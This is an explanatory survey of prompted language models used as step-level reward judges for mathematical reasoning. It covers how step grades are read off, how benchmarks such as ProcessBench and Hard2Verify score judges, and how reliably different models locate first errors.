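# Prompted language models as step-level reward models, and how reliable their grades are

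## How a language model is prompted to grade reasoning steps

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a piece of written reasoning, such as the solution to a maths problem. A step is one segment of the solution, usually a paragraph. Most PRMs are trained on solutions whose steps are already labelled. A developer can also skip this training and prompt a general-purpose language model to grade the steps. A model used this way is a prompted judge, which papers also call a "critic model" or "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model).

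Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. A program compares the last line with the answer key and returns right or wrong, which is easy wherever an answer key exists. But a solution can reach the right answer through bad steps, and when the answer is wrong, the feedback doesn't show which step caused the error. Step grading provides process supervision, which gives feedback on every step and so shows where the solution went wrong.

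Developers mostly use step scores to choose between solutions or to train models. In best-of-N selection, a generator model writes N solutions and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In guided search, the program scores unfinished solutions and extends only the promising ones. In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as the reward for training the generator. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also includes filtering training data among these uses.

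In its standard set-up, *PRISM* (2026) prompts one general model, gpt-oss-20b, to write solutions, grade their steps and rewrite them using the grades. If the old version has score s and the rewrite has score s′, the rewrite replaces it with probability min(1, (s′/s)^(1/T)), where T controls how strongly the scores affect the choice. A mistaken grade can therefore change which solutions are kept.

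### Where step grading came from

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of process-based and outcome-based supervision. It used grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step that either stated something incorrect or made the correct solution impossible to reach without undoing that step. After cleaning, their annotations gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

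The two approaches had similar final-answer error rates. Without reward models, the rate was 23.5% for training on final-answer correctness and 22.3% for training on human-written solutions. Their reasoning differed much more. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 12.4% of those from the best model trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers had a faulty step, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. Surprisingly, reward models trained only on final-answer labels agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels. The paper notes that this may be specific to the dataset.

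A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems, a stronger base model and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. In the main phase, they stopped at the first negative step. The team mostly showed them solutions that the current PRM rated highly despite a wrong final answer, because the PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each.

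The resulting PRM, a fine-tuned GPT-4, solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems by choosing among many sampled solutions. It beat both an outcome-supervised reward model and a majority vote over final answers, by a margin that grew with the number of samples. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the DeepMind result to scale, since a small amount of process supervision roughly matches a large amount of outcome supervision, while a larger amount does better.

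Labels on this scale are expensive. The OpenAI team collected nearly 1.09 million and dropped about a quarter, partly because some served only for quality control. Every labeller in the main phase first had to pass a 30-question screening test. Later groups looked for substitutes, the best known of which is the Monte Carlo label. To label a step, a program has a model write many continuations from that point and counts how often they reach the correct final answer. This requires an answer key and a lot of computation, but no annotator. The resulting label estimates the step's value, meaning the chance of eventual success. Liu and colleagues distinguish value from correctness and point out that a logically correct step need not have a higher chance of leading to the right answer. A model prompted to say whether a step contains an error is grading correctness.

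### Trained scorers and prompted judges

A trained PRM is usually a classifier. The developer takes a language model, replaces the layer that predicts the next word with a small one that outputs a score, and trains the model on labelled steps. The model then scores every step in one pass over the solution, which is fast but produces no explanation.

A second design trains the model to check each step in prose before giving a verdict. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prompted a reasoning model (a model trained to think at length before it answers) to check solutions from PRM800K. They kept just 1,000 written checks whose verdicts matched the human labels and fine-tuned models on them. Fine-tuning the largest model took four and a half hours on a single graphics processor.

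A prompted judge can write out its checks in the same way, but nobody has fine-tuned it to grade. It can be a reasoning model or an instruct model, which follows instructions but answers without thinking at length first. Papers use the term "generative PRM" loosely. Liu and colleagues, for example, apply it to both prompted judges and fine-tuned verifiers, so a claim about generative PRMs may not apply to a model that has had no training as a grader.

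Prompting requires no step labels, so a developer who moves from algebra to chemistry or program code can rewrite the instructions instead of commissioning a new dataset. People can also read and check the model's written critique. When a stronger general model comes out, the developer can switch to it the same day, and evidence surveyed by Liu and colleagues suggests that models that reason better also tend to grade better.

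A prompted judge takes much longer than a classifier because it writes a critique, while the classifier makes a single pass. Khalifa and colleagues also found that untrained judges were sensitive to the wording of the instruction and sometimes returned no usable verdict, for instance because the model started solving the problem itself. A developer can run a prompted judge without labels, but needs at least some labelled solutions to check whether its grades are accurate.

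### Three ways to read off a grade

A solution has to be split into steps before it can be graded step by step. Blank lines are the usual boundary, but they are unreliable because some models break after every line and others put several deductions in one paragraph. To make paragraphs match logical steps more closely, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model re-divide every solution in *ProcessBench*, a collection of 3,400 maths solutions in which human experts marked the first error. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) describes a similar method for text without clear breaks, such as code.

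One item from ProcessBench will serve as an example throughout. The problem asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, wrote a solution in five steps, which the benchmark counts from 0:

- Step 0 recalls that the cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1 subtracts 360° and gets cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2 claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and concludes that cos 208° = cos(−28°).
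- Step 3 notes that the cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
- Step 4 answers n = 28.

Step 2 is wrong because it omits the minus sign in the identity cos θ = −cos(180° − θ). In fact, cos 208° is about −0.88, while cos(−28°) is about +0.88. The solution should have used cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which gives n = 152.

The simplest way to get a grade from the judge is to ask for one number, the index of the first error. The ProcessBench prompt contains the problem and then the solution, with each paragraph enclosed in numbered tags. The model must critique the solution paragraph by paragraph and return the index of the paragraph where the earliest error occurs, or −1 if there is no error. It must put the index inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command for framing an answer, so that a program can find it. For the cosine item, the correct output is 2.

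The prompt is brief and does not define "error". The human annotators, by contrast, had the reference solution and guidelines that listed mathematical, logical and conceptual errors, as well as errors of completeness, such as a missing justification. Some disagreement between a judge and the annotators may therefore come from different standards, especially over how much justification a step needs.

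**A label for every step.** The judge marks each step right or wrong. In *PRISM*, it writes one line per step, with a short note and a grade of +1, 0 or −1. One call to the model can cover the whole solution, or the program can make a separate call for each step and include the earlier steps as context. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* argues for separate calls because a single call may exceed the length of text the model can handle, and because the model examines a step more thoroughly when the call is only about that step. ProcessBench solutions average 7.56 steps, so separate calls would typically mean seven or eight per solution, compared with one for the index read-out. A program can always turn labels into an index by taking the earliest step marked wrong.

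**Token probabilities.** Neither read-out so far shows how close the decision was. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. A program with access to these probabilities can look up those of the two label tokens, say "+" and "−", and rescale them to add up to 1. If "+" has probability 0.54 and "−" has 0.06, with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens, the probability of "right" is 0.54/0.60, or 0.9. The judge may write out its reasoning before the label, as in *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, or give the label straight away.

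Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use the version without reasoning. Their prompt sets the model up as a strict mathematical judge, presents one step per turn and allows only "+" or "−" as a reply. From the probabilities they compute a score for each possible position of the first error. For an error at step j, the score is

log p(wrong at j) + the sum of log p(right at t) over all steps t before j.

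For the verdict "no error", the score is the sum of log p(right) over all the steps. The final verdict is the one with the highest score. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the score for a first error at step j is the log of the probability that every earlier step is right and step j is wrong. Each step's probability is conditional on all earlier steps being marked "+", so a single pass through the solution is enough to compute every score.

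The table applies this to the cosine item. The probabilities of "right" are invented for illustration and come from no model.

| Step | Invented p(right) | Probability that the first error is here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.342 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.154 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.072 |
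| No error | | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.287 |

This rule finds the mistake because "error at step 2" scores 0.342, higher than the 0.287 for "no error". A rule that uses the same numbers but checks separately whether each step is more likely right than wrong would accept the whole solution, because every step's probability of being right is above 0.5.

The two rules disagree because they answer different questions, not because of an arithmetic error. The threshold applies to one step at a time, while the formula compares complete accounts of the solution, and on these numbers the chance of an error somewhere is 71%. The factors for steps 0 and 1 appear in both leading scores and cancel, which leaves 0.40 for a first error at step 2 against 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.336 for no error. The modest probabilities at steps 3 and 4 therefore change the verdict on step 2.

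Each rule has a weakness. With a threshold, someone has to choose the value, which need not be 0.5 (0.65 would have caught step 2). For two trained PRMs that output plain scores, Zheng and colleagues picked the value that worked best on one labelled part of their benchmark, which requires labelled data. The formula needs no threshold, but it is harsher on longer solutions. Suppose a judge gives every step a 0.8 probability of being correct. For a seven-step solution, "no error" is still the most likely outcome, at 0.210 against 0.2 for a first error at step 0. For an eight-step solution, "no error" drops to 0.168, so the formula places the error at step 0, even though every step has the same probability of being correct.

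Scoring a whole solution, as best-of-N selection requires, also means choosing how to combine the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities, which would give the cosine solution 0.287. Taking the minimum would give 0.6. Gadetsky and colleagues select answers by the score of the last step, which would be 0.8. A solution's reported score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the read-out and the rule for combining the steps.

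### Why the steps after an error are hard to grade

Step 3 of the cosine solution states that cos(−28°) = cos 28°, which is true but useless because the solution should not have reached −28°. Step 4 follows from step 3 but gives a wrong answer. Whether these two steps are "correct" depends on how the word is defined.

Researchers use different conventions for labelling the steps that follow a mistake. For Uesato and colleagues, a step label means that all the steps so far are correct, so everything after the first major mistake counts as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues avoided the problem by supervising only up to the first mistake, which also made labelling cheaper and simplified the comparison with outcome supervision. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of frontier models' solutions to olympiad problems, counts any step derived from an earlier mistake as incorrect, as in competitions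 where only a fully correct solution earns full points. It rejects "error carried forward" marking, which gives credit for sound work on a wrong intermediate result.

For the cosine item, the strict rule labels the five steps right, right, wrong, wrong, wrong. The error-carried-forward rule marks the last two steps right instead, so two graders who agree on the mathematics could still differ on two of the five labels.

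The prompt for a judge model has to specify how to grade steps that follow an error. Gadetsky and colleagues tell the model to answer "−" for every step after the first incorrect one. The *PRISM* prompt tells the judge to assess each step independently, which suggests that later steps can still be graded as correct. If the prompt doesn't specify a rule, the judge's labels on later steps may follow either one, and a comparison with human labels will then mix up grading errors with differences of convention. Zheng and colleagues cite this ambiguity as their reason for asking only for the earliest error.

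### Scoring the judge

Once the task is to find the first error or report that there is none, a judge can fail in two directions. It can miss errors, or it can object to sound work. Accuracy on flawed solutions is the share of flawed solutions for which the judge names exactly the right step. Accuracy on sound solutions is the share of sound ones that it passes. Zheng and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean. They call it F1; "balanced F1" is a clearer name, since F1 usually means a combination of precision and recall. With a for accuracy on flawed solutions and b for accuracy on sound ones,

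balanced F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A judge that passes everything has a = 0 and b = 1, so its balanced F1 is 0, but its plain accuracy equals the share of solutions that are sound. In the part of ProcessBench drawn from the MATH dataset, 406 of 1,000 solutions are sound, so a judge that always returned −1 would be 40.6% accurate without finding any errors. One small instruct model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, came close to this, passing 98.3% of the sound solutions in that part and locating 3.4% of the errors. The ordinary average of those two figures is about 51, while the balanced F1 is 6.5.

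For a solution with an error, the judge gets credit only if it returns the correct step. A judge that returned 3 for the cosine item would have detected an error but would get no more credit than one that passed the solution.

This strictness also lowers chance level far below 50%. A seven-step solution allows eight verdicts, so a program that picks one at random is right one time in eight on both flawed and sound solutions, for a balanced F1 of 12.5%. If first errors are spread evenly over the steps, tuning how often the program answers "no error" raises this to about 15%. In ProcessBench the errors cluster in the early steps, which a program could exploit without reading the solutions. Even if a quarter of all first errors fell on one step, a program that guessed only that step or "no error", in the best proportion, would reach about 22%.

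When a judge sees one step and must classify it as right or wrong, random guessing classifies half of the right steps and half of the wrong steps correctly, for a balanced F1 of 50%. A judge that scores 50% on such a test has shown no ability to tell good steps from bad, but 50% on locating the first error is more than twice the score from random guessing.

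## Locating the first error in human-annotated solutions

Zheng and colleagues released ProcessBench in December 2024. Many papers on step grading report a score on it, so how it works affects a large share of the claims about prompted judges.

### Building the benchmark

The problems come from the test sets of four public datasets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which both go up to olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, but only the eight strongest wrote those for OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The twelve models range from 1.5 billion (1.5B) to 72 billion (72B) parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model and the usual measure of its size. The benchmark has 400 solutions to GSM8K problems and 1,000 from each of the other sets, and half the solutions in each set reach the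 right final answer.

The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an exam on the task. They were still sometimes unsure of the right approach to a problem, so the team gave them the reference solutions. Three annotators labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth, and kept the solution only if three gave the same label. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions during annotation. The benchmark therefore lacks the cases that divided the experts most, so it is probably easier than an unfiltered sample.

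The labels also show that a correct final answer does not guarantee correct steps. Among solutions with the right answer, the share with at least one flawed step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A program that only compared the last line with the answer key would accept 500 of the Omni-MATH solutions, 259 of which contain an error.

That last figure applies to open models of 2024, judged by a strict standard under which a missing justification can count as an error. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, studied physics solutions by three much stronger models and did not count omitted proofs as errors. They found a false step in 24 of 154 solutions with the right answer, or about 16%.

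### Size, family and release

Zheng and colleagues gave each model the index prompt described earlier. They collected eight answers per solution from each open model and scored the most common one. The table shows balanced F1, averaged over the four sets.

| Family | 7B–8B | 14B | 32B | 70B–72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Instruct | 13.6 | | | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 32.6 | 52.2 | 49.3 | 61.2 |
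| Qwen2.5-Coder | 6.7 | 37.8 | 56.1 | |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 19.9 | | | 45.5 |
| Llama-3 | 11.1 | | | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1 | 5.1 | | | 52.7 |
| Llama-3.3 | | | | 58.0 |

The paper concludes that performance rises with size within a model family. In every family with more than one entry, the largest model outperforms the smallest, often by a wide margin. But in the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, the 14B model beats the 32B model by about three points.

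The breakdown by type of solution explains the reversal. On OlympiadBench, the 14B model located 31.5% of the first errors and passed 78.8% of the sound solutions, while the 32B model located 25.3% and passed 95.9%. On the other three sets, the larger model was also less accurate on flawed solutions and more accurate on sound ones. The 32B model probably answers "no error" more readily, and so passes more flawed solutions along with the sound ones. The published figures don't prove this, because some of its failures on flawed solutions may come from naming the wrong step.

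The 32B model has a lower balanced F1 than the 14B model but gives slightly more correct verdicts overall, about 1,800 out of 3,400 compared with about 1,750. These counts come from weighting the published percentages by the size of each set. The 32B model has the lower balanced F1 because that score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, which stays close to the lower one. The 14B model is still the better choice when the main aim is to find errors, since it located about 760 of the 2,221 first errors, compared with about 670 for the 32B model.

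Size also does not predict the score across releases. Three Llama models with 70B parameters scored 29.1, 52.7 and 58.0. On MATH, the oldest located only 13.0% of first errors while passing 93.3% of sound solutions. Llama-3.1 located 35.4% but passed only 75.6%, and Llama-3.3 improved on both figures, with 43.3% and 94.6%. On OlympiadBench, Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.3 tied at 46.7, although Llama-3.1 located somewhat more errors (35.1% against 31.0%) and Llama-3.3 passed far more sound solutions (94.1% against 69.9%).

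Specialised training in mathematics didn't help either. Qwen2.5-Math-72B scored 45.5, well below the general model of the same size. On OlympiadBench it accepted 97.3% of the error-free solutions but located only 19.5% of the errors. Training a model to solve problems apparently doesn't make it good at critiquing other solutions, at least in this generation. The 32B model tuned for code, however, beat its general counterpart by almost seven points.

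### Opposite faults in small judges

Several of the small models score below chance because they lean heavily towards one verdict. Some pass almost every solution and others almost none, and balanced F1 is low in either case. A below-chance score therefore doesn't show that a model has no ability to find errors.

On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B located 44.4% of the first errors (about 92 of 207) but accepted only 6.2% of the sound solutions (12 of 193). Qwen2.5-Coder-7B located 7.7% of the errors (16) and accepted all the sound solutions. Their balanced F1 scores are close, at 10.9 and 14.3.

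If a developer used these models to filter training data, Llama-3.1-8B would discard nearly all the good solutions, and the Coder model would let most of the bad ones through. An instruction to be stricter might improve the Coder model but could only hurt Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B are also over-critical, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B is too lenient, like the Coder model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct falls in between and does poorly on both measures, locating 40.6% of errors and passing 33.2% of sound solutions.

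The Coder model's perfect record on sound solutions is somewhat suspect. When it gave one greedy answer (always taking the most probable next token) instead of voting, it passed only 20.2% of them and located no errors. Lenient grading is unlikely to explain this, since a lenient judge would pass most sound solutions. More likely, many of its replies contained no usable index, and voting masked the problem.

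### Harder problems and the first reasoning models

Scores fall as the problems get harder. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the best open instruct model in the test, scored 76.2 on GSM8K and 52.2 on Omni-MATH. Almost all of the loss came from flawed solutions, where its accuracy dropped from 62.8% to 36.6%, compared with a drop from 96.9% to 90.9% on sound solutions. Length explains part of the drop, since flawed solutions average 5.3 steps on GSM8K and 8.6 on Omni-MATH, and a longer solution has more steps that the model can wrongly pick. Even so, a model that finds just over a third of the errors in olympiad-level work isn't much use as an error detector.

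Zheng and colleagues also tested two reasoning models. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model from the Qwen team, averaged 71.5, and OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9. OpenAI's instruct model GPT-4o scored 61.9, about the same as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

QwQ has the same number of parameters as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which scored 49.3. On Omni-MATH, QwQ located more than twice as many errors as the instruct model (55.7% against 24.1%) but passed far fewer correct solutions (68.0% against 92.5%). o1-mini avoided this trade-off, locating 74.8% of errors and passing 91.7% of correct solutions on the same set. It used a single answer per solution, while QwQ used eight votes.

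At the end of 2024, every instruct model in the test was unreliable as a prompted judge, at least on olympiad problems, but it was already hard to say the same of o1-mini.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Small models improved first. *DeepCritic* (2025) reports results for two small reasoning models, made by training ordinary models on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Prompted as judges, the 7B Qwen version averages about 61 over the four sets and the 8B Llama version about 59. The best instruct models of the year before scored about the same with roughly ten times as many parameters. The Llama version passed 79.3% of the sound GSM8K solutions, compared with 6.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Evidently, only some small models are extremely one-sided judges.

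Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the broadest recent set of scores in *LSR-Ben*. They ran every model with its thinking mode off, and seven of them with it on as well.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.1 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.3 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 83.4 | 84.4 |

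Among the Qwen3 models, turning thinking on shrinks the gap between 4B and 32B from almost twelve points to three. A 4B model with thinking on scores higher than QwQ-32B-Preview did in 2024, and higher than any instruct model in the original test. Models without thinking have improved too. Kimi K2, a large open model, reached 75.2 with thinking off, and Gemma 3 27B reached 60.7.

*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports similar figures for OpenAI's models: 84.6 for GPT-5, 83.5 for the open model gpt-oss-120B, 82.1 for GPT-5-nano and 73.9 for gpt-oss-20B. Small differences between papers mean little, since prompts and sampling methods vary. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, scored 58.0 in the original test, which used voting, and 52.6 in the LSR-Ben experiments, which averaged three runs.

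*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which introduces a method for training PRMs, still compares its models with five prompted 7B or 8B judges from the 2024 test. The best of the five, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scores 32.6, and the paper's own 7B model scores 40.2. Comparing models of similar size is reasonable, but Qwen3-8B is also that size and scores 59.3 without thinking. The five older scores therefore badly understate how well current prompted models perform.

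### How much room is left at the top

None of the newer scores above beats the 87.9 that o1-mini reached in 2024. On OlympiadBench, GPT-5 scored 80.6 and o1-mini scored 87.2, though o1-mini is unlikely to be better at math. Scores in this range probably no longer track skill very closely because the labels are uncertain.

Zheng and colleagues don't give the score of a single human annotator, but their agreement rates allow a rough estimate. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that they kept, the first three annotators agreed at once on 47.8%. Another 25.6% needed a fourth annotator and 26.6% a fifth. In the first group all three annotators had given the final label. In the second group two of the first three had, and in the third group two of the first four. If the order of the annotators was random, the chance that any one of the first three gave the final label was

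0.478 + 0.256 × 2/3 + 0.266 × 1/2 ≈ 0.78.

The same calculation for error-free Omni-MATH solutions gives 0.92, so a single expert would have a balanced F1 of about 85 on this set. The equivalent F1 is about 92 for GSM8K, 90 for MATH and 87 for OlympiadBench, and the average across all four sets is about 88.

This estimate favors the experts because each annotator's own vote helped decide the label, the most disputed solutions were removed, and the annotators could see the reference solution, which the judges could not. A new expert without those advantages would probably score lower. The best prompted judges therefore already match the labels about as well as an individual annotator does. A gap of three or four points between two such judges may only mean that one judge's standard for missing justifications is closer to the annotators'.

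Most of the remaining disagreement is about where the error is. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) scored judges at three levels of strictness. With eight votes per solution, gpt-oss-120B gave the right verdict on 84.7% of ProcessBench when it had to name the exact step. Accepting a neighbouring step raised this to 90.4%, and asking only whether the solution contained an error raised it to 96.2%. (These are plain accuracies. The paper also reports an F1, but defines it differently from ProcessBench.) DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max showed almost the same pattern. Wu and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is saturated as a test of whether judges can detect an error. They attribute this to its solutions coming from models that don't think before answering and so make elementary mistakes.

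The yes-or-no test is also easier than it looks, because a judge that can solve the problem can often answer correctly by checking only the final answer. Zheng and colleagues removed the rare solutions with a wrong final answer in which the annotators found no error, so all 1,700 wrong-answer solutions in the benchmark are flawed. A program that only compared final answers with an answer key would correctly classify about 85% of the benchmark as flawed or sound. A judge has to examine the steps to find the errors in the 521 flawed solutions that end in the right answer, and to locate the error in any flawed solution.

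Human experts also find it hard to locate the first error. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators read 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether there was an error, but only 43.4% of the time on the exact step, or 64.3% when a neighbouring step counted. In the main study, the physicists' labels matched those from a debate between two language models on the exact step in 51.4% of the cases where both named a step. ProcessBench labels should be more reliable because three people had to agree on each, but some of the judges' near misses are probably steps that another expert would also choose. Zheng and colleagues warn that wrong labels may remain, particularly on the olympiad problems.

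### Beyond short solutions with a known answer

ProcessBench contains few proofs. According to *Hard2Verify*, only 10.3% of ProcessBench problems are open-ended, and the rest have a single answer that a program can check. Its solutions are also short by current standards, so *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) left it out and used two other benchmarks with substantially longer reasoning. A high score on ProcessBench is good evidence that a judge can check a page of routine algebra, but much weaker evidence that it can check a forty-step argument by a frontier model.

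Contamination is also possible. The problems come from public test sets, and the error labels have been public since December 2024, so either could be in the training data of later models. A judge that had memorized a problem's answer could identify a solution with a different answer as wrong, and one that had memorized the label could also locate the first error. Outsiders can't easily check for this, because developers rarely publish their training data. The published labels can't have affected the scores of o1-mini and the other models in the original test, although those models may have been trained on the problems.

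ProcessBench also covers only mathematics, and there is direct evidence that scores on it don't carry over to other subjects. Sun and colleagues applied the same task to 3,595 solutions in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three annotators labelled most of the solutions, and the team kept those on which a majority agreed. With thinking off, Gemini-3.8-flash fell from 83.4 on ProcessBench to an average of 63.8 on these solutions, DeepSeek-V3.2 from 79.8 to 55.4, and GPT-5.5 from 72.7 to 50.1. Turning thinking on raised GPT-5.5's average to 58.9, still 21 points below its mathematics score with thinking on.

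Some of this drop is due to the length of the solutions, which average 13.7 steps, nearly twice as many as in ProcessBench. Gemini-3.8-flash did worst on deductive reasoning (48.3), where the solutions are longest at 21.1 steps, and best on inductive reasoning (76.0), where they average 10.7. Length can't explain all of the drop, because the model scored 67.6 in physics and 55.3 in chemistry on solutions of similar length.

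In Sun and colleagues' breakdown, GPT-5.5 flagged a step before the annotated first error in 41.7% of flawed solutions. It accepted the earlier steps and then missed the error itself in only 18.1%. For Gemini-3.8-flash, both figures were about 24%. Sun and colleagues take the low accuracy on flawed solutions as a sign that models overlook errors, but the GPT-5.5 figures don't support this. Either GPT-5.5 rejects sound steps too often, or some of the early steps it flagged have real faults that the annotators missed. Someone would have to reread the flagged steps to find out which.

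## Grading proofs written by frontier models

*Hard2Verify*, released by Salesforce researchers in October 2025, tests judges on harder material than ProcessBench does. The team collected 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, a contest for university students in North America. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem, divided into steps. The team discarded solutions with garbled text or a few very long steps, which left 200. Of these, 78.5% answer open-ended problems, such as requests for a proof, so a judge usually can't grade a solution just by checking its final answer.

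The solutions are also long. Wang and colleagues measured an average of about 2,000 tokens over only 9.3 steps, compared with about 760 tokens for the olympiad-level solutions in ProcessBench. Each step-level verdict therefore covers more than twice as much text as in ProcessBench.

Fifty-two annotators graded the solutions, and 35 of them had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They had the official solutions for reference, and each model-written solution went through one round of grading and three of review. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, for a total of more than 500 hours. The annotators marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as wrong. Only 42 solutions had no wrong steps, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote four of those, out of its 72 solutions.

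These low numbers are partly due to a strict standard. A step counts as wrong if it builds on an error, uses a theorem whose conditions don't hold, leaves out a case or draws a conclusion that the earlier steps don't justify.

The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, the judge marks every step right or wrong. In the second, a program converts those labels into a verdict on the whole solution, failing it if the judge marked any step wrong. In the third, the judge gets a different prompt and returns the index of the first wrong step, as in ProcessBench. All three tasks are scored with balanced F1. Random guessing would score 50 on labeling steps and about 10 on locating the first error.

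### Scores for the original judges

GPT-5 scored 69.7 at locating the first error, and GPT-4.1 scored 21.3. Two open instruct models did fairly well on ProcessBench but very badly here. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fell from 61.2 to 16.4, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Llama named the correct step in 2 of the 158 flawed solutions.

The table shows nine of the 23 prompted judges. The first two columns of figures are percentages, and the last two are balanced F1.

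| Judge | Right steps passed | Wrong steps caught | Step labels | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 78.6 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93.1 | 57.3 | 70.9 | 45.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.9 | 36.0 | 51.8 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 96.8 | 15.3 | 26.4 | 16.4 |
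| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 2.5 |

The reasoning models ran at their highest thinking setting, and both thinking time and prompt format affect these scores. The best of the trained PRMs scored 37.3 at locating the first error.

Model size again predicts grading accuracy poorly. On step labels, the 7B, 14B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct scored 22.8, 47.6 and 26.4. The 14B model caught about 254 of the 780 wrong steps, and the 72B model about 119. At locating first errors, Qwen3 scored 34.3 with 8B parameters, 37.3 with 14B and 26.8 with 32B. The Qwen3 differences are less certain because they come from few solutions. The three models located 36, 38 and 25 of the 158 first errors, which does not establish that the 32B model is worse but gives no sign that its extra size helped.

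### Passing nearly every step

The 23 judges vary far more in their accuracy on wrong steps (10% to 79%) than on right ones (84% to 98%). The weakest judges accept nearly every step. Some small models rejected nearly every solution on ProcessBench, but no judge did that here.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang et al., 2025) also found that strong and weak judges accepted sound proofs at almost the same rate and differed mainly in how many flawed ones they caught. The pattern held on this benchmark and on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 olympiad proofs that experts marked from 0 to 7.

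A developer who wants to keep only sound proofs could filter them by a judge's verdicts on whole solutions. Llama-3.3-70B would pass 173 of the 200 solutions, but only 41 of those (24%) are sound, barely better than the 21% in the unfiltered set. GPT-5 would pass 46, of which 36 (78%) are sound.

Llama flagged about 96 steps, and the annotators had marked about 79 of those as wrong. A developer could reasonably act on a lenient judge's objections while ignoring its approval.

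The prompt for step labels may have made the judges more lenient. The annotators' guidelines required them to check the conditions of every theorem, verify any claim that a case "follows by a similar argument", and mark a proof's conclusion wrong if the proof missed a case. The judges' prompt includes the rule about steps that build on errors, but its only other criteria are that a step's content be correct and consistent with the problem and the earlier steps. A judge could follow this prompt and still pass a true claim that the proof hasn't justified. The wording can't explain the gap between judges, though, because GPT-5 caught 78.7% of the wrong steps with the same prompt.

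### Two errors that a judge missed

In *Hard2Verify*, ByteDance's open reasoning model Seed-OSS-36B accepted 97.0% of the right steps but caught 36.5% of the wrong ones. The paper describes two errors that the model marked as correct.

In a solution to problem A6 from the 2023 IMO shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held for one input and then treated it as an identity between polynomials. Equality at one point does not justify matching coefficients. For example, x + 1 and 2x are equal at x = 1 but have different coefficients. The proof needed equality at more points than the degree of the polynomials. The annotators rejected the step for this reason, while Seed-OSS passed it without mentioning the generalisation from one input.

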